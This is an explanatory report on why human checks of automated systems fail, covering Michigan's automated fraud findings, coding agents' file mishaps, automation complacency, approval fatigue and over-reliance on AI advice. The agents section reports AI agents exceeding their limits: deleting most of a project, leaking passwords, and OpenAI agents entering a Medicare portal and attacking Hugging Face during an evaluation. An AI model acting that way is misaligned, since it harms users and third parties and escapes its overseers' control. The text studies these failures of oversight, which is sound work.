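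Many errors remained even when staff were involved, and the main reason seems to have been a rule for averaging wages. Staff who decided cases applied the same "logic trees", or branching sets of rules, as the software. Partway through its review of the cases that staff had handled, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5 per cent (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The other reversals made up about 13 per cent of the 14,454 findings. The total number of reversals may overstate the number of innocent people, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many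 employers were slow to do.

Michelle Davison's case shows how little human involvement could do to prevent harm. Employees are named beside all but one of the steps recorded while the agency was deciding her case. The agency mailed the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a later notice came back undeliverable. She phoned with a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. The agency then issued a fraud finding, and she did not win a late appeal until May 2017.

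Federal rules required the check that was missing. A public employee had to establish the facts and decide whether someone was eligible. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm hired by the agency, also recommended that an examiner review the software's proposed decisions. That review would still have favoured agreement with the software, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The firm also recommended averaging and advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. Staff thought fraud findings were too hard on claimants, and their reluctance may have been a useful safeguard.

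Michigan's officials stopped sooner than Australia's. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit (FOX 17, 2016). The state's Auditor General published a critical report in June, and the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August but kept collecting money on old ones. It took tax refunds and wages from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016, based on findings that the software had completed within seconds and outside office hours. She admitted reporting her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake.

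In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a settlement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). According to the district court, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its findings. By August, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

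Appeals corrected few of these errors in time. They resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about one in fourteen, and nobody appealed the other 62,784 findings. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

### AI agents

AI agents can cause similar problems on people's own computers. A coding agent may carry out hundreds of file operations in one session with all its user's permissions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"), in which the agent acts without asking.

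Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it had any effect. Zhong and colleagues sorted 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without approval, which Zhong and colleagues link to approval fatigue. In 31, the request for approval contained too little information. Six reports fall into both groups. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do, so even a user who reads every request carefully may miss the danger.

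Failures in the program that carries out the AI model's commands contributed to 218 reports, compared with 168 for mistakes by the model itself. Reports often had more than one cause. For example, one user of the code editor Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

Most users noticed the damage at once (83 per cent, where reports included this information), but often too late to recover all their files. Among reports that said whether users could recover their files, 23 per cent described a total loss and another 17 per cent a partial one. Only 31 per cent described damage that was easy to repair, for example with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. So even when a person sees the result immediately, a check beforehand may still be needed.

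Users could have avoided many of the file losses, since backups are cheap and familiar. Backups cannot help when an agent leaks a password, because the recipient still knows it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and requires the user's permission before the agent opens sensitive files. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agents detected the damage and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. These results are promising, but users did not have the tool when the earlier losses occurred, so it could not have prevented them.

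Companies can also be slow to notice what their own agents do. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, but OpenAI did not discover this until August or tell the government until September. The dates do not show how much harm resulted, if any. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

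### The limits of case evidence

These cases don't show how often unchecked systems cause harm. People who post about coding agents are more likely to mention a deleted project than a session in which nothing went wrong. The agents have millions of users, so 290 reports could mean the risk is very small, but it could also be larger because some victims never complain and others never find out that an agent leaked their passwords.

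Michigan's figures are better in this respect because the agency reviewed every finding that nobody had appealed, which gives a rate for that scheme. But Robodebt and MiDAS are well known because they went wrong, and public inquiries rarely examine benefits software that works. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to list automated schemes before knowing how they turned out, choose some at random, and recheck a random sample of decisions from each.

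Defenders of automation can also point out that officials and programmers make mistakes too. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped deciding fraud cases automatically, administrative law judges reversed or changed the unemployment agency's decision in 41 per cent of appeals. This suggests that removing automatic decisions had not made the agency reliable, although the figure is not the error rate of unaided officials, since appeals often bring out facts that the agency did not have. Programmers sometimes delete the wrong folder, as agents do, and Zhong and colleagues did not compare the two.

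The harm a system does depends on how many decisions it makes as well as on its error rate. Australian compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, so even if they had got every one wrong, they would have needed 19 years to harm 381,000 people. Robodebt processed about 20,000 cases every week. Software with the same error rate as an official can therefore hurt far more people before anyone stops it, though an accurate system working at that pace could also help people much sooner than officials could.

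A fair comparison would randomly assign similar benefit cases to officials alone, software alone, or software with an official who has the time, evidence and authority to overrule it. Assessors who did not know which group a case came from would work out the correct decision from payslips and other records. They would count the debts wrongly imposed and the overpayments missed in each group, and record how long the errors lasted and what the checking cost. A fourth group, in which officials had to approve each decision but had no time to read the file, would help separate the effect of checking from the effect of merely having a person present. Researchers could similarly compare agents and programmers by giving them the same tasks on copies of real projects.

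## Why people stop watching a system that usually works

The clerk in the benefit office stopped opening payslips after some weeks of good recommendations. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency, and it is the most direct support for the third premise, that checking weakens as a system runs reliably and unattended. The classic evidence comes from simulated cockpits. In 2026, several studies looked for the same effect in people who supervise AI agents.

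### What counts as complacency

A person is complacent only if monitoring the system is part of their job, they monitor it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. A tenant who believes an incorrect letter produced by software is not complacent, because checking the software is not part of the tenant's job.

The standard is the hardest part to apply. Suppose the office had worked out that opening one payslip in ten was enough, and a bad file got through among the other nine. The clerk would have met the standard, so the miss would be bad luck or a sign that the office had chosen a poor standard. Without a standard fixed beforehand, people can call anyone complacent after an accident just for missing a failure.

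Failing to check counts as complacency only if performance suffers. A clerk who checks no payslips in a month when the software makes no mistakes does no worse than a careful one, so researchers can measure complacency only when the system fails. They usually arrange these failures themselves.

A complacent clerk may be working as hard as they can and skip the payslips to get through the queue, so complacency does not always mean laziness, even though the word suggests it.

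Complacency also differs from trust, which is an attitude. A clerk who distrusts the software may still skip the payslips for lack of time, and one who trusts it may open every payslip because the manager insists. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) presents a scale for how prone a person is to complacency across many situations, and treats this tendency as similar to trust but distinct from it.

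Complacency is easily confused with the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection over a long watch. The decrement can occur without automation, as when a lifeguard watches a quiet pool all afternoon. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that attention declines quickly whatever a person's expertise or motivation, and that even military personnel and experienced meditators have lapses. A clerk who conscientiously reads every payslip will therefore probably miss more errors at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m., whereas a complacent clerk may already have stopped reading them by 9 a.m. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing people who have been watching for equally long but whose systems behaved differently.

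### The flight-simulator experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, made this comparison and reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experimenters measured how often people noticed when it failed.

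The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some people it stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the other group. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

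The most likely explanation for the gap between the groups is that people with a steady system gave more of their attention to steering and fuel. Both groups had been watching for the same time, so the vigilance decrement cannot explain the gap. The failures were also not too hard to see, because people saw them when they had no other work.

Some people in the constant condition had a steadily good routine, and others had a steadily poor one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent mistakes keep people alert. Perhaps people settle on a way of dividing their attention and revise it only when the system's behaviour changes. If so, a clerk with steadily mediocre software might relax too, though a clerk whose software got every third file wrong probably wouldn't.

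The experiment shows that monitoring can weaken within half an hour. It involved few people and no real aircraft, and each person flew for two hours in total, so it does not establish what happens over months of real work.

### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the benefit office, the clerk has to answer the phone and open new files to keep the queue moving, but can accept a finished recommendation without looking at the payslip behind it. Each time the clerk checks a payslip and finds nothing wrong, checking the next one seems less worthwhile. The clerk therefore checks less often, and eventually the software makes a mistake in a case the clerk hasn't checked.

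The review found complacency in experts as well as novices. This makes sense if the problem lies in attention, because an expert clerk can recognise a yearly bonus on a payslip only after opening it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice with a system that works gives people more experience of checking and finding nothing, which may strengthen the habit of not checking. Practice in which trainers plant errors is different, because people who check can find something.

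They argue that complacency overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight, and that attention is central to both. In their view, both result from how the person, the situation and the automation interact. A manager who blames only the clerk therefore overlooks the sixty files and the screen that shows a recommendation without its evidence.

If the office had people monitor and do nothing else, it might swap one problem for the other, because the vigilance decrement would probably set in over a full day. People who only monitored in the 1993 experiment did so in half-hour sessions.

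### Whether it is rational to check less

Someone could object that the clerk is behaving sensibly, because time is limited, the software is nearly always right, and a person who checked everything would get little else done. On this view, the clerk is making a reasonable decision about what to check, and it is unfair to call that "complacency".

A short calculation shows how much of this is right. Let a check cost *c*, let the system be wrong with probability *p*, let an error cost *L*, and let a check catch a share *d* of errors. On average a check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

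*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose that opening a payslip to check it takes the clerk 2 minutes and catches half of all errors, and that each missed error leads to 600 minutes of complaints and corrections for the clerk. The clerk then saves time by not checking if the software gets fewer than one in 150 files (0.67 per cent) wrong.

But the tenant who falls behind with the rent loses far more than the clerk does. If the tenant's loss is 100 times larger, using it instead of the clerk's makes the threshold 100 times lower.

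| | Counting the clerk's loss | Counting the larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | 600 minutes | 60,000 minutes |
| Checking pays if the software is wrong more than | once in 150 files (0.67%) | once in 15,000 files (0.0067%) |
| Clean checks needed before stopping | about 900 | about 90,000 |

If software is wrong once in 1,000 files, checking all 1,000 takes the clerk 2,000 minutes and saves the clerk 300 on average. The same checks save 30,000 minutes of the larger loss. The clerk's best choice is therefore to check far less than would be best for everyone else, and the clerk's reasoning is correct. The objection is a sound defence of the clerk, but it does not show that the tenants are safe.

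Ordering the clerk to check may not help much either. Suppose a glance takes 12 seconds, a tenth as long as a proper check, and catches 5 per cent of errors, a tenth as many. A clerk who must check but gains nothing from it will find a glance the quickest way to comply. Every file is then marked as checked, but 95 per cent of the errors still go out.

Nobody tells the clerk the value of *p*, so the clerk has to estimate it from experience (last row of the table). If errors come at a steady rate, about 900 checks without finding one are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the clerk's own threshold. At sixty files a morning, that takes three weeks. The stricter threshold requires about 90,000 such checks, or six years of mornings. A few weeks of good recommendations can therefore justify stopping by the clerk's own threshold, but they provide almost no evidence about whether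 stopping is safe for the tenants.

The error rate may also vary over the year. If most employers pay bonuses in December, error-free results from March to May are weak evidence that the software handles bonuses correctly. A clerk who has stopped checking by June will not notice if the rate changes in December.

There is also some evidence that people fall short of the best strategy for monitoring automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. That counts against the view that they had simply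 adjusted well to a good system. But the result depends on the penalties in that simulation. In the benefit office, the best amount of checking does depend on reliability, because the formula includes *p*.

### Programmers and silent defects

Programmers who use AI agents face a problem like the clerk's. The agent writes the code, some automatic tests pass, and the programmer has to decide whether to look further. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python programming skill as intermediate.

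Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The program with the visible failure failed the automatic tests and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The one with the silent defect passed the tests but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants had been told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

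In one task, the agent's program for adding up a club member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have revealed the error. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it at once, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each person got and found that few of the misses came from doing nothing.

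| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, and 2 more by other routes |

The biggest drop was between the first two rows. Many people reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its own work without saying what to look for. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not understand it. A manager who counted tests and messages would have thought people were actively supervising the agent in nearly every case.

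Some people may have missed defects because they lacked the skill to see them, rather than through complacency. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The share fixed also ranged from 8 per cent in the hardest task to 75 per cent in the easiest. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, which suggests that some stopped too early, although repairing a defect also takes time. One participant said that the tasks felt low in stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort, which is roughly what the calculation would predict.

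The effect of task order is closer to what happened in the flight simulator. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50 per cent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent). A single success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

The difference is large, but the second figure comes from only six people. Across the whole study, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, at 40 and 38.9 per cent. The tasks also differed between the two orders, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

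Participants also saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the set-up or from suspecting a trap, which one participant admitted to. Their confidence hardly changed, so they were no better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

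The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described becoming complacent. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they had deliberately checked less because the task did not matter much, which is closer to the rational choice in the calculation. Several had noticed their lapse only after something went wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist.

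### Approval fatigue

Checking permission requests from coding agents is very repetitive. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue. Some users turn the requests off. According to Zhong and colleagues, they accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

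Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This number alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests probably concern harmless commands that an attentive user would approve too. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they clearly read some things before agreeing. But they also have more reason to reject a plan, since even a sound one may not be what they wanted.

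To test whether people notice a request they ought to refuse, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

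The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue. It could also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were hasty from the start, unless each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point. But testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue that built up during the session can explain only a small part of the misses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and some may have already developed the habit of approving requests in their usual work.

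The company also has an interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that an automated check, called auto mode, would replace manual approval as the default on several of its plans. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, far more than the testers did. The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so a person reviewing every request alongside it would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Users who see so few failures will have even less reason to watch.

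People describe their own decisions more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The practitioners said they consider how risky an action is, how much it affects and whether it fits the task. They also said they look more closely when the task is important, and less closely when they are short of time or trust the agent. This sounds sensible, but people who describe what they usually do may leave out the requests they never read. The confidence of the programmers in the study of silent defects is also a reason to treat such self-reports with caution.

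Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. If a tool stopped asking about a type of action after 50 approvals, it could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule. The paper also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The agent sometimes did more than it should have, and in most of those cases a person had explicitly approved the action.

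### What experienced users do

The third premise would be in doubt if people who had used a reliable system for a long time supervised it as well as they did at the start. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that they might. New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They do so in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

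In Anthropic's interpretation, people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees this change as a sign of active monitoring.

The Decoder, a technology news site, took a less favourable view of the same data, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". There are other reasons to doubt that the interruptions show good supervision. A user who is asked to approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases), but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per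 cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. Nobody planted errors for users to find, so the number of interruptions cannot show how many errors they missed.

Another weakness of the comparison is that only people who like the tool are likely to reach 750 sessions. Those who lost a project after 20 sessions may have quit, and the later figures would then exclude them.

Experienced users may also have good reason to step in less. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The *p* in the calculation had probably fallen, so fewer checks were worth making. But these two trends don't show whether people reduced their checking by the right amount.

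Laboratory studies cannot settle this either, because people use real systems for much longer. A later Anthropic report on about 400,000 sessions found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, while each person in the 1993 experiment spent only two hours in the flight simulator.

People also supervise the most complex work least closely. Anthropic used its own model to classify actions by agents that other companies had built on its technology. It found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Some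 companies may review the finished work later, where Anthropic cannot see it, but the reviewer may then have to find one wrong step among hundreds without having followed any of them.

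## Why people accept wrong advice from a machine

A clerk who opens every payslip can still approve a wrong decision. Suppose the clerk sees that the software has counted a yearly bonus on the payslip as a monthly wage, but assumes the software must have allowed for this somehow. The clerk approves the decision, and the tenant loses the payments. This is automation bias, which differs from complacency because the clerk did look at the payslip but trusted the software over it.

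The office needs to know which problem it has, because more time for checking would help the complacent clerk but might do little for the biased one. The office can't tell from its records, which show an approved wrong recommendation in either case. Some cases also fall between the two. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems to attention, and a tired clerk may look at the word "bonus" without taking it in.

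Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. People flew a simulated aircraft, some with the help of a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse at monitoring than those who did not. They missed problems when the computer failed to alert them (errors of omission), and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

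The errors of commission are the better evidence of bias, but some people may have followed the computer without looking at the other instruments, which would be closer to complacency. Skitka and her co-authors allowed for both in a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, a review of chatbots in infectious disease medicine. They suggested that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information and less likely to think hard about the information they have.

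### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers can't directly observe how much weight someone gives to advice, so they usually measure over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, so it differs from trust, as complacency does.

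The number of wrong recommendations that people accept is not enough to measure this. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 files and the clerk, after seeing its advice, decides 50 of them correctly. If the clerk would have decided 80 correctly without the software, the advice has cost 30 correct decisions. If the clerk would have managed only 50 anyway, the advice has cost nothing, and the clerk needs training in reading payslips. A fair measure therefore uses only the cases where the system is wrong:

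over-reliance = share correct without advice − share correct with wrong advice

A clerk who ignored the software altogether would never accept wrong advice, so researchers also need to measure how often people accept right advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both rates. In it, 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model's help. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer, and their judgement made a large difference to what they did when they disagreed with the model.

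| | No supporting source | A supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician adopts the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model was wrong but a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer 65 per cent of the time. They adopted correct advice with a source only slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time. Without a source, they gave up a correct answer 8 per cent of the time and adopted correct advice 34 per cent of the time. A supporting source therefore made physicians much more likely to follow the model but worse at telling its good advice from its bad.

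These rates also determine how often the model must be right for its advice to help. If either the physician or the model is right in each disagreement, advice with a supporting source helps on balance only when the model is right in at least 46 per cent of disagreements, compared with 19 per cent for advice without a source. However, nobody assigned the sources at random. Wrong answers that came with plausible sources may have been harder to spot even without them, and physicians who already believed an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

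Measurement is harder outside medical questions with known answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer can be partly right, and that people also ask about relationships and careers, where there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

### Doctors and wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on BI-RADS, a standard scale. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made it up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

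Radiologists rated a far smaller share of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

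The drop may overstate over-reliance, because the higher figures come from mammograms shown with correct suggestions, which may have raised those figures above what radiologists would have achieved alone. If so, the wrong suggestions reduced performance by less than the drop implies. A wrong rating is also not necessarily a missed cancer. But the drop is so large that it is hard to believe the wrong suggestions did little harm, especially since every radiologist had the image on the screen.

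Studies with other kinds of advice have found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians treating real patients accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. This led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10 per cent of cases.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25 per cent. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7 per cent figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25 per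 cent in a quarter of the assessments, for example, the experts would have given up a correct judgement in at least 27 per cent of the cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors diagnosed written cases less accurately when a chatbot's advice contained planted errors, even though they had been trained to use AI. Explanations do not seem to fully solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

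### Questions the model gets wrong

Most of the medical studies did not measure whether AI makes people less willing to say "I don't know" when they have no good evidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for advice. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

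In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6 per cent. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In three later experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. The table shows the results per 100 questions in the third study, which reminded people of the payments before every question.

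| | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| AI available, no payments | 11 | 2 | 87 |
| No AI, payments | 27 | 41 | 32 |
| AI available, payments | 16 | 8 | 76 |

Access to AI did two kinds of damage. People who would have declined to answer gave wrong answers instead, and some people who would have been right on their own were wrong. Only the second is over-reliance in the strict sense, but the first can be just as harmful. At 10 cents a question, people without AI would have lost 50 cents per 100 questions, and people with AI would have lost $6. Both groups would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

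Across the experiments without payments, people answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In the one experiment without payments that measured confidence, it was 29.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The effect on how often people answered "I don't know" was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Capraro told IBM's online magazine, Think, that this looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

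The study used questions chosen because the model fails them, so nearly all the advice was bad and the results show fairly directly what bad advice does. With a mixture of right and wrong advice, the gains on some questions would have hidden the losses on others.

For the same reason, the results cannot show whether AI makes people less accurate in general. If people scored 90 per cent when the model was right, and the other figures stayed the same, access to the model would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 23 per cent of questions. Models newer than Step 3.5 Flash often answered most of the six questions correctly, though all those tested failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

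Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. This is less convincing, since the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot has answered a hundred film questions correctly has good reason to trust its next answer over a vague memory of a uniform. The participants may have expected too much of the model on this kind of question, rather than weighed its answer badly once they had it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

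People's response to payments of just ten cents is some evidence that they had not been weighing the advice carefully. When money was at stake, they asked for advice less often (for 4.5 questions out of six, down from 5.3) and got more answers right, although the quality of the advice had not changed. But Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payments on "I don't know" answers, and they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

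### Effort, fluency and surrender

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that following advice saves effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey's review, notes that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. The effect of the 10-cent payments fits this explanation, since people put in more effort when they stood to gain from it. The tumour-cell study fits it less well. Time pressure made the experts' estimates less accurate when they followed wrong advice, but it did not make them give up correct judgements more often.

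Fluent writing may also mislead people. A human adviser may hesitate when unsure, but a chatbot can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake this fluency for reliability, and that citations and a confident tone make the problem worse. The physicians' response to supporting sources is consistent with this. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

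The radiologists saw only a suggested rating and still followed it, so fluency can't be the whole explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text strengthens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving different people the same wrong answer in confident prose, in hesitant prose or as a single word.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, they distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one task but keeps thinking. For example, a clerk who adds up wages with a calculator is offloading, but one who lets software decide whether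 a tenant deserves money, without ever forming a view, has surrendered.

Shaw and Nave tested the idea on 1,372 people with questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 parts? Many people think of 100 minutes before they work out that the answer is five. The researchers secretly varied whether the AI's answers were right. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payments nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

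These experiments cover reasoning as well as film trivia, and anyone who thought the puzzle through could have caught the error. "Surrender" describes what people do better than it explains why. People may check so little because they want to save effort, trust fluent text or reasonably believe that the AI is better at puzzles. The payments in the film experiments suggest that people who surrender can still use their own judgement when they have a reason to.

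### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect could mislead even a clerk who thinks hard about the advice. It means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they come partly from the same source. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an announcement from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

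In the benefit office, suppose the gross pay on a payslip puts the odds that a tenant earns too much for the benefit at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The software's recommendation to stop the payments is based on the same figure, so it adds no evidence. A clerk who treats it as an independent second opinion multiplies four by four and gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Then the tenant phones with an explanation that should divide the odds by eight. The correct odds are now 1 to 2, so the tenant probably qualifies, but the clerk arrives at 2 to 1 and stops the payments.

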